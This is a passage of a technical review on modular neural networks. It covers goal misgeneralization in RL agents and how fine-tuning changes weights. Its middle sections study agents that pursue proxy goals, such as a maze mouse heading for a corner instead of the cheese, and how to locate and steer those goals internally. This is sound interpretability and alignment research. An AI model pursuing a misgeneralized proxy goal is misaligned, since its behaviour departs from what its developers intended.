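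Plain RIMs did much worse in a later test. In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, then tested them in larger rooms without further training. Three of the researchers had helped design RIMs.

| Agent | Success in larger rooms | Success in the largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 19% |
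| RIMs | 89% | 2% |
| RIMs with two-speed training | 100% | 47% |

In two-speed training, the weights of the active modules change quickly, while the weights that control attention change slowly, over longer stretches of experience. The idea is that the skills needed may vary between situations, but how to choose among them should change little. When the researchers swapped the two speeds, the agents did worse.

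Madan and colleagues also found that quickly updating only the active modules worked much better than quickly updating all of them. When agents trained in an easier environment continued training in a harder one, RIMs with two-speed training adapted better than an ordinary LSTM. But two-speed training also improved an LSTM, so part of the gain came from the training schedule rather than the modules. Plain RIMs, which had the same kind of modules as the most successful agents, did worse than the undivided network in the largest rooms.

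### Separate pathways for separate inputs

A division that matches the task can help a great deal when familiar inputs appear in new combinations. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute a bell-shaped surface, the two-dimensional Gaussian

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)).

The training points came from the two quadrants of a circle in which x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test points came from the other two. Every value of each input therefore appeared in training, but no positive value appeared with a negative one.

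The researchers compared three architectures. In the modular network, each input passes through its own group of neurons before later layers combine the results. The fully connected network has the same number of neurons and layers but no such separation. The bottleneck network resembles the modular one, including the narrow point where the results meet, but its first layer mixes the inputs.

The modular network was almost as accurate in the held-out quadrants as in the training ones. The other two networks were much less accurate in the held-out quadrants. Since the bottleneck network also failed, the narrow connection alone does not explain the modular network's success. The modular network's two modules had learned x₁² and x₂², up to a constant factor and an added constant, and these functions work equally well whatever the signs of the inputs. The modular network also did much better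 than the others on held-out patches of randomly generated surfaces, which again combined separate functions of the two inputs.

Even the modular network failed badly outside the training quadrants in about 2 or 3 of every 20 runs, although it fitted the training quadrants themselves. In the simplest version of this failure, each module squares its input but keeps the sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. If both inputs are 0.5, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the answer is correct. If the inputs are 0.5 and −0.5, the total is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the network gives f = 1 instead of the correct value of about 0.37.

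Both solutions use the same modules for the same inputs and agree on all the training data. Which solution a network learned depended on its random starting weights. The "coin" and "right end" selectors in CoinRun pose the same problem. But in most runs the division led to the right function, which the other architectures failed to find.

### Training that encourages modules

The researchers had wired the separate pathways by hand. In other experiments, Qian and colleagues began with fully connected networks and tried to make modules form during training. Each network had to compute four unrelated functions, f₁(x₁) to f₄(x₄). The researchers added noise to each neuron's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. When α was zero, the noise variance was the same for every neuron, and the networks mixed the four inputs. When α was 1 or 2, more active neurons were noisier, and the connections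 separated into four modules.

This is because a mixed network has to cancel out irrelevant inputs. Suppose that x₂ contributes 5 to the first output through one neuron and −5 through another, so the two contributions cancel exactly. If each then varies randomly and independently by about 10%, or 0.5, their sum varies by about 0.7. A network that has no path from x₂ to the first output avoids this error.

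Qian and colleagues turned this cost into a penalty that works without adding noise. For each connection, it multiplies the squared weight by the squared activity of the neuron that sends the signal:

L = Σ W² h².

Ordinary weight decay penalizes only the sum of W², so the penalty is no higher when a network mixes the inputs than when it keeps them apart. Training with it did not produce modules.

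When a task required the network to blend two of the inputs before applying the functions, training with the new penalty produced three modules in the first layer, where the blending happened, and four separate modules in later layers. The modules thus formed around the variables that the task used, even though two of these were not among the original inputs.

With enough training data, networks trained with the penalty also had lower error under noise absent from training than networks trained with weight decay. This advantage appeared as the modules formed. Modularity may have caused the improvement, but the penalty could also have reduced the error directly, because the researchers derived the penalty from the harm that this kind of noise does.

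Forming modules in this way takes a lot of data. To find out that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs training points close enough together to compare. Qian and colleagues estimate that D separate inputs require about

βD · (L/Δx)^D

training points. L is the range of each input, Δx is the distance over which the functions look roughly straight, and β allows for error. If L/Δx is 10, this comes to 200β points for two inputs and 40,000β for four. Simulations confirmed that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

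By the time the modules form, the training data already cover the input space densely, so few new combinations remain for the modules to help with. Qian and colleagues suggest that the modules help later, when an already modular network learns new tasks, much as evolution may have given brains modules that each individual reuses. They ran held-out tests only on the hand-wired networks, so their results do not show that modules formed in training improve generalization to new regions of the input space.

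### Groups of experts in a language model

A similar question arises for mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small networks, called experts. The skills needed for a subject may still be spread across most of the experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model whose experts form groups that can work without the rest. The model has 14 billion weights and 128 experts in each layer, 8 of which are active for any one token.

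Their method relies on the fact that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. If pₜ is the router's distribution over experts for token t, and the document has T tokens, the router first calculates the average

(1/T) Σ pₜ.

The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool, and each token's experts must come from that pool. The pool can differ between documents, and its size d varies at random from one document to the next so that the finished model can work with expert groups of many sizes.

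The usual training penalty for uneven use of experts could undermine this method, because applying it to a few documents at a time pushes each document to use many experts. Wang and colleagues instead balanced expert use across a much larger set of documents, so each document could still rely on a small pool.

The researchers compared EMO with a standard mixture of experts that had the same architecture and training data. With all the experts available, the two performed similarly. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 42.4% for the standard model, but it was slightly worse at school mathematics. They then removed all but the experts that the router used most for a given subject and tested the model on that subject.

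| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 128 | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 16 of 128 | About 3 points | About 15 points |

A single worked example was enough to choose a suitable group of experts. Randomly chosen groups did far worse, and their performance quickly fell to chance as the groups got smaller.

Both models had the same number of experts, so the difference must come from how training organized them. The standard model's experts specialized in features such as prepositions and definite articles, which occur in texts on every subject, while EMO's specialized in subjects such as health or politics. This is strong evidence that separate parts are useful on their own only if the division matches how people want to use them.

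Choosing experts adapts a model to a subject with little computation and without changing any weights. But Wang and colleagues chose each group using examples from the subject they then tested, and did not test whether EMO handles unfamiliar kinds of text better than a standard model does. A small group of experts could even be more fragile under a shift if the new inputs require experts that the researchers removed.

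Wang and colleagues also trained a group of 32 experts separately and then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts on their own, perhaps because the router could again send tokens to experts that had not received the extra training.

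## Where a trained agent's goal is located

Most of the modules described so far hold skills or knowledge. Predicting goal misgeneralization from a network's structure also requires finding what determines the target an agent pursues. One of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained is useful to study because it misgeneralizes and its choices are easy to follow.

### Channels that track the cheese

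Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a simulated mouse trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese is outside that block, the mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead.

Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. They used three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and walking distances from the separating square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Straight-line distance made a difference even after they controlled for walking distance. The mouse can't walk through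 walls, so being visibly close to the cheese seems to attract it more than the length of the route would justify.

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. A convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of grids called channels, and each number in a grid records how strongly a learned pattern appears at that place. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues ran the network on mazes with the cheese in different places and inspected these grids by eye. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers followed the cheese's position.

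To test whether these channels affect the mouse's moves, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' values with those from another. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the mouse's most likely move at the separating square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly by carrying the cheese's position, though they also carry some other information.

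The researchers could also steer the mouse by hand. They set a single number in channel 55 to 5.5, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. To measure their control over the mouse, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n moves that lead directly to a square and calculated

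(p₁ · p₂ · ... · pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

It is less clear whether these channels contain the mouse's goal. They carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, and a mouse that avoided cheese would need the same information. Editing channel 55 makes the network misrepresent the cheese's position, but the tendency to approach cheese may come from elsewhere in the network. If the mouse has a selector of the kind described earlier, these channels could be one of its inputs.

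### Competing pushes

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels seem to push the network toward a particular move. The researcher built two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese started up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. In mazes like those used in training, the way to the cheese was almost always up when the channel's total activation was above 30.

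In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, a high total no longer indicated the direction of the cheese, but the mouse still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73 behaved almost the same way for moves to the right. During training, the route to the cheese was nearly always also the route to the corner, so a channel could learn to signal a direction without distinguishing between the two destinations.

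The researcher then changed the values of channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. Channel 121 thus contributes to the misgeneralization but is far from the whole cause. In another test, the researcher zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important, and the mouse still headed for the cheese.

These results suggest that many channels contribute to the scores for particular moves and that the final layers add up these contributions. Suppose the corner is up from a junction and the cheese is to the right. If the contributions total 6 for "up" and 5 for "right", the mouse goes up and misses the cheese. Reducing one channel's contribution to "up" by 2 would make the mouse go right, even if that channel contained no representation of the corner.

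Turner, who worked on the study by Mini and colleagues, describes ways to separately adjust the mouse's attraction to the cheese and to the top right corner. The team recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse ignore the cheese. Adding a similar "top right vector" drew it to the corner. The two edits also worked together, within limits.

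Training rewarded both the attraction to the corner and the attraction to the cheese. Going toward the corner brought the mouse near the cheese, but it then had to find the cheese within the block. If the two attractions compete to determine where the mouse goes, it is a mistake to ask which single goal it learned. Predicting its behavior in a new maze would require estimating how strong each attraction will be there. The three distances that Mini and colleagues used already provide fairly good estimates without any knowledge of the network.

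### Choosing among several targets

An agent with several targets would benefit more than the mouse from separating the choice of target from navigation. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes such an agent in Heist, a game in which the player collects blue, green and red keys in that order, opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. The researcher trained a small network with five convolutional layers and placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of a T-shaped maze.

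The first layer had separate detectors for some of the four objects. In later layers, the same channels responded to all four at different levels, and these levels had an average correlation above 0.93. The agent's current target therefore has no channel of its own and depends partly on how active the shared channels are.

In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher added 4.8 to every number in one layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time and still navigated well. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. In another test, the researcher set activity to zero for chosen regions of the maze, and the agent always went to a region where the activity was unchanged.

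The researcher also trained simple classifiers on each layer's activity to predict the current target and the direction of the next move. In the third convolutional layer, accuracy was 99.3% for the target and 63.6% for the direction. In a later layer, it fell to 76.8% for the target and rose to 67.3% for the direction. The network thus seems to identify its target before it computes how to reach it, much as an agent with a selector and a navigator would.

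These findings mostly come from one network at one point in its training. The large additions and subtractions also push activity outside its normal range, so they may redirect the agent through a mechanism it doesn't normally use to choose targets.

### Locating a skill in Sokoban

Skills can be easier to locate. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a recurrent network plans its moves in this game. The network has 96 channels, each laid out like the puzzle's grid. The researchers inspected them all and found that 59 store planned routes. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means the agent plans to push a box right from that square.

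The network builds a plan in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. It activates short route segments next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend these segments a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it, so that another route can emerge.
4. When two routes require different moves from the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

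To check that these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute their values from the current screen. The share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take the alternative move the researchers intended 86.3% of the time. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks that started from different random weights.

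Because the researchers understood how the agent plans, they also knew which weights to change to help the skill survive a distribution shift. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, without retraining the network, enabled it to hold longer plans and solve a 40 × 40 puzzle.

The agent's preferences are harder to separate from its planning. The agent loses 0.1 points per step in training, so a faithful internal measure of reward would rate long routes lower than short ones. The route channels do not record this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because segments grow at a limited speed and the shorter route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Its preference for short routes is a by-product of how it plans, so changing how it plans could also change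 the preference.

### Reading a whole policy

Another approach is to train an agent whose entire policy people can read. A decision tree determines each move through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether there is lava in the square ahead. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) developed a method for training such trees directly by reinforcement learning. After they removed redundant branches, their trees averaged about 50 nodes, counting both tests and final moves.

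One tree was trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent reached the goal consistently, but its tree contained no rule for finding the goal. The agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava.

Marton and colleagues could see from the tree alone that the agent had not learned the task. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Ordinary neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by reading their weights. The team then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random places. The new tree included rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the changed grids.

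This is a forecast from internal structure, and it worked because the researchers could read every rule. It didn't depend on dividing the policy into modules. Marton and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure.

Reading a tree that imitates a neural network is riskier. On a pendulum swing-up task, where scores closer to zero are better, an ordinary network scored −191 and a small tree copied from it scored −1,251. A copy that behaves so differently is a poor guide to the original. The directly trained tree scored −323, but on a simulated moon landing it scored −57 against the network's 241. Readable policies can therefore perform much worse than neural networks.

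### Preferences across 298 agents

Brown and Young predict an agent's goals from its training history, without examining the network's internals. The agents they trained in sequence on colored shapes provide a baseline that predictions from internal structure would have to beat.

Each agent moved through 8 × 8 mazes, which it saw as images. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object. Agents trained for one or two stages, each with a fixed goal and lasting 3 million steps. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Including the agents trained with distractors, there were 298 agents with 190 different training histories.

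In the two-object tests, Brown and Young ran every agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs and recorded how often it reached each object first. The single score they fitted for each object gives the probability that the agent chooses one object over another:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Training did not require an agent's choices to fit such scores, since an agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The scores were 89.73% accurate on pairs left out of the fitting, which therefore shows that the agents' preferences are coherent. The scores come from each agent's own choices in the test mazes, so they do not predict its preferences from its training history.

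The effects of the second training stage depended on the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Training on one goal could also limit what an agent learned from the next. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, the second stage strengthened its preference for red, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red already led it to approach the red cross, so it had less to learn about the shape. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

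### Simulating how values form

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by a list w of ten numbers, one for each of the four colors and six shapes. An object's features form another list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw.

The table S, which is the same for every agent, describes how strongly each feature drives learning and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. In the fitted model, the cross shape has the greatest strength, at 8.9, and black, which is also the color of the maze walls, has one of the lowest, at 1.6.

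If the goal is the only object in the maze, the model agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−v). Training increases

J = p + τ[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

The first term rewards reaching the object. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the model agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The parameter τ sets the strength of this effect. The model changes w in the direction that increases J fastest, which is

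(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

This change shrinks to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so the object's value stops rising there. If training continues to that point, the new list is

w(new) = w(old) + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

Suppose S leaves every feature unchanged, all ten numbers start at zero, and τ is 0.5, so that training raises the goal's value to 2. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond each have a value of 1. A red cross then starts with a value of 1 because it is red, and the update raises it to 2 by adding 0.5 each to red and cross.

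| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After both stages, the diamond has kept its value, red has gained, and the cross has only half the value it would have had without the first stage. If we offer the agent a blue diamond and a blue cross, the model predicts it will choose the diamond 51% of the time, the cross 31% and neither 19%, although its latest goal was a cross. The first stage lowers the cross's value even more with the fitted parameters, which give the cross shape a value of about 0.3 after both stages and 1.6 after training on the red cross alone.

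Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has already learned one signal for food learns less about a second signal that appears with the first. Brown and Young drew on a classic model of this kind of learning.

### The forecast to beat

The model uses the same 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents, while each network has 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes (one object, the other or neither) match the observed ones.

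| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All training stages, ignoring order | 0.153 |
| All training stages in order | 0.151 |
| Each agent's own choices, one value per feature | 0.125 |
| Each agent's own choices, one value per object | 0.092 |

The error was almost the same (0.153) on training histories that the researchers had not used to fit the model. A version fitted only to one-stage agents predicted two-stage agents much better than assuming equal probabilities did. Taking order into account improved the predictions very little overall, so order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation.

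The 88% accuracy mentioned earlier for this model depends on the scoring method. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the model picked the preferred object 79% of the time, and the version that used only the last stage picked it 72% of the time.

A forecast from a network's structure would need to beat these figures to justify the extra work of examining the network's internals. The last two rows of the table show room for improvement, since values fitted to each agent's behavior describe it better than its training history does. Some of this gap may come from the chance differences between random seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, which a forecast from structure could take into account. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their data don't show how much of the gap comes from seed differences.

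Prediction was also easier with their model than it would be for most forecasters, because the researchers knew which colors and shapes mattered and assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. For an agent with more complicated goals, nobody may know which features to include.

### Goals that are partly outside the agent

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* disputes the assumption behind the search for a goal's location, which is that the goal is inside the agent. Its example is a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. The mouse finds cheese because the yellow things in its environment are cheese. The goal of finding cheese therefore depends partly on the environment, and someone examining the mouse's brain might find only the goal of looking for something yellow.

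The paper's second argument is that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways. The paper illustrates this with an experiment in which up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. The paper also cites research on mice whose neurons track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can behave purposefully without representing its final goal.

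The failed classifiers support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. They give reason not to expect a universal code for goals, but they don't show that a particular network's target is unreadable. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, which makes raw weights hard to compare across networks. Mini and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one network and watching its activity as they moved the cheese.

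The argument about yellow things is harder to dismiss, but it need not prevent forecasting. If inspection reveals that a mouse is looking for something yellow, we can predict that it will ignore white cheese and approach a yellow ball. That is more useful than knowing that it has always found cheese. In a real example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, but many of the agents relied mainly on the red or the green part of the image. To forecast an agent's behavior, we need to know which feature it responds to and where that feature will appear in the new environment.

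Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a practical way to combine internal and external evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to navigate grids of up to 15 × 15 squares presented as text. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions.

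The team compared the model's moves with the best moves on both the real grid and the reconstructed one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid. This distinction matters for forecasting because an agent that has the right goal but misrepresents its surroundings needs a different correction from one that has the wrong goal.

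In behavioral tests, the model also responded to objects that had no use in the task. When the researchers put a useless key on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the model picked it up 67.3% of the time. They suggest that it may associate keys with progress in games. The agents that collected surplus keys behaved similarly, but this model is far more capable and its instructions stated the goal.

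The reconstructed maps are still weak evidence about what causes the model's moves. Overall, the model's moves were optimal on the real grid more often than on the reconstructed one. An open grid often has two equally good moves, so some mistakes would be optimal on even a wrong map by chance. Arghal and colleagues also overwrote the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Overwriting a single layer at the positions they had used to reconstruct the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they overwrote every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move.

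## How much of a network fine-tuning changes

If a network is modular, retraining it after a small shift should mostly change the part that went wrong. Researchers have looked for local changes in a network's layers, individual weights and circuits. A change can be local by one of these measures and widespread by another. Even a very local change can leave the mechanism that produced the old behavior in place.

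### Tuning one block of layers

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers on one distribution and then fine-tuned them on a small amount of labeled data from another. They tuned one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. Their seven data sets covered three kinds of shift. Input-level shifts corrupted the images, for example with noise. Feature-level shifts kept the same classes but changed what they contained, such as which vegetables appeared in the "vegetables" class. Output-level shifts changed how features relate to labels. CIFAR-Flip reversed the order of the labels, so class 0 became class 9 and class 1 became class 8. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a misleading attribute stopped predicting the label.

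| Shift | Data set | Best part to tune | Accuracy, tuning that part | Accuracy, tuning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CIFAR-C | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Input | ImageNet-C | First block | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Feature | Living-17 | Middle block | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Feature | Entity-30 | Middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Output | CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Output | Waterbirds | Last layer | 89.9% | 88.0% |
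| Output | CelebA | Last layer | 86.2% | 82.2% |

The difference on Living-17 is within the margin of error, but the overall pattern is clear, and two natural shifts also fit it. Tuning the earliest layer worked best for medical images from different hospitals, where the lighting varies, while tuning the last three blocks worked best for satellite images from different regions, where the buildings vary.

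Lee and colleagues connect these results to the independent causal mechanisms principle. If a shift changes one step in the process that generates the data, only the part of the network that reverses this step should need to change. They make the idea precise for a network with two layers,

f(x) = v · φ(Bx),

where B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. If a shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ undoes it. If a shift multiplies every correct output by t, changing the last layer to tv is enough. In either case, tuning only the other layer may fail.

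They also prove that, when new data are scarce, tuning only the first layer can reach zero error in cases where tuning both layers never does. For example, suppose a network without φ computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and x₂ was always 0 in its training data. In the new environment, the correct answer is x₁ + 3x₂, but the only new example has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Tuning only the first layer raises b₂ to 3, which makes every answer correct. Tuning both layers in tiny steps raises v to about 1.88 and b₂ to about 1.59. Their product is 3, so the network gets the new example right, but it now multiplies x₁ by about 1.88 instead of 1.

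These results show that certain changes are sufficient, but ordinary fine-tuning may make others too. In the example, it alters both layers. Lee and colleagues also found the best block by trying each one on data from the new distribution, rather than predicting it from the network's structure. In another test, they damaged one block with random noise and tuned each block in turn. Tuning the damaged block usually worked best, but not always. When the damage was in the last layer, tuning the block before it worked equally well (92.0% against 91.8%).

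Changing only a small part of a network has worked less well in later tests. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) examines networks that approximate solutions to physics equations. When the shapes in the problems changed, tuning only the output layer and the settings that rescale activity, together 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a new network from scratch. Freezing all the old weights and adding new components equal to 5% of the network came close to full fine-tuning, with an error of 0.0412 compared with 0.0387.

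*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tests whether the choice of layers matters when correcting a classifier's mistakes. None of the 35 possible choices of three layer groups out of seven changed accuracy by more than about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. The experiment concerned mistakes on one test set, so it is not direct evidence about distribution shift, but it is a good reason to compare a chosen set of layers with all the alternatives.

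The output-level shifts are the closest comparison for a learned goal. If a goal were encoded in the last layer, tuning that layer would overwrite it. The earlier layers would still compute the features the goal relied on, so the network could probably relearn it quickly.

### Few weights, spread everywhere

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of language models before and after further training. Across seven algorithms and ten models, reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed 85% or more.

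Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except in the layers that rescale activity, which hardly changed. The updates also had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can alter a layer's output. For example, an update to only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes 0.1% of its weights but can have the full rank of 1,000. Reinforcement learning thus changed few weights but could alter a layer's output in almost every direction.

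Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights mattered by repeating two training runs and updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and more than 90% of their weights ended at the same values as in the originals. The sets of weights changed in runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

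The main cause they identified is how closely the training data resemble the model's own output. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, even though the training was supervised. When a preference-learning method used unfamiliar data, less than 8% stayed the same. Removing a penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference. A smaller change in the data goes with fewer changed weights, which resembles the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. But that hypothesis is about mechanisms, and these results don't show that the changed weights share a function.

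### Whether rounding hides the changes

Part of the explanation is that language models commonly compute with BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Training stores a more precise copy of each weight in FP32 and rounds it to BF16 before use. A change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size usually disappears in the rounding.

A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its rounded BF16 value changes. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so the change takes around 13 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of rounded weights stay the same from one step to the next, although about 99% of weights receive a nonzero training signal. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026)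 reports the same gap in five kinds of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, where few weights change in BF16 and many more change in the higher-precision copy. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that at still lower learning rates, a weight that drifts steadily crosses a rounding boundary about every 50 to 200 steps.

Over a training run, many small changes add up and become visible. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared released models using a test matched to BF16 rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by 0.00001 or less, so a tiny weight could double and still count as unchanged. With the stricter test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed a smaller share of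 weights than supervised fine-tuning did, but that share was as high as 64% in these models.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They argue that rounding cannot fully explain the sparsity, because training accumulates small changes in a more precise format. On their account, each step of reinforcement learning stays close to the current policy, and the shape of the pretrained network steers larger changes toward some weights and away from others. Rounding then hides the small changes to those other weights.

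The network computes with the rounded weights, so hidden changes have no effect on behavior until they cross a rounding boundary. The sparsity is therefore real in the network people use, but it is weak evidence that training selected a few weights for a particular job.

### Sensitivity to each weight

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, look for a cause that comes before rounding. They measure how sensitive a model's answers are to each weight θᵢ with a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information,

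Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the average is over answers that the model itself produces. They prove that the average training signal gᵢ for the weight satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ √E[a²] · √Fᵢ.

The term a depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, it is the reward for an answer minus the average reward for that prompt. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the model is right half the time, √E[a²] is 0.5. A weight with Fᵢ = 0.000001 then has an average signal of at most 0.0005.

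Many weights have low Fisher information because they change the scores of the likely next words by similar amounts. After "She drank a cup of," a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally has little effect on which one the model chooses. At the start of training, the average Fisher value was 16% of what it would have been if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely, and after 1,000 steps it was 4%.

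Fisher values also helped identify which weights to train in a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the 1% with the strongest training signals. Training only the top 0.1% by Fisher value achieved 85% of the improvement from training every weight, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Zhang and colleagues chose these weights before training began, so the Fisher values successfully predicted where learning could take place, but they don't predict what the model will learn because they don't depend on the reward.

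The theory covers the average signal at a single moment, not the total change over a training run. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also rescales each weight's signal by the signal's recent size, so a weak signal does not necessarily produce a small step.

### Why a sparse update is not a changed module

Scattered changes can affect many functions at once, unlike a change to one module. Suppose training changes a random 20% of the weights in a layer whose neurons each have 1,000 inputs. Practically every neuron will then have some changed input weights, which could affect any function that uses the layer.

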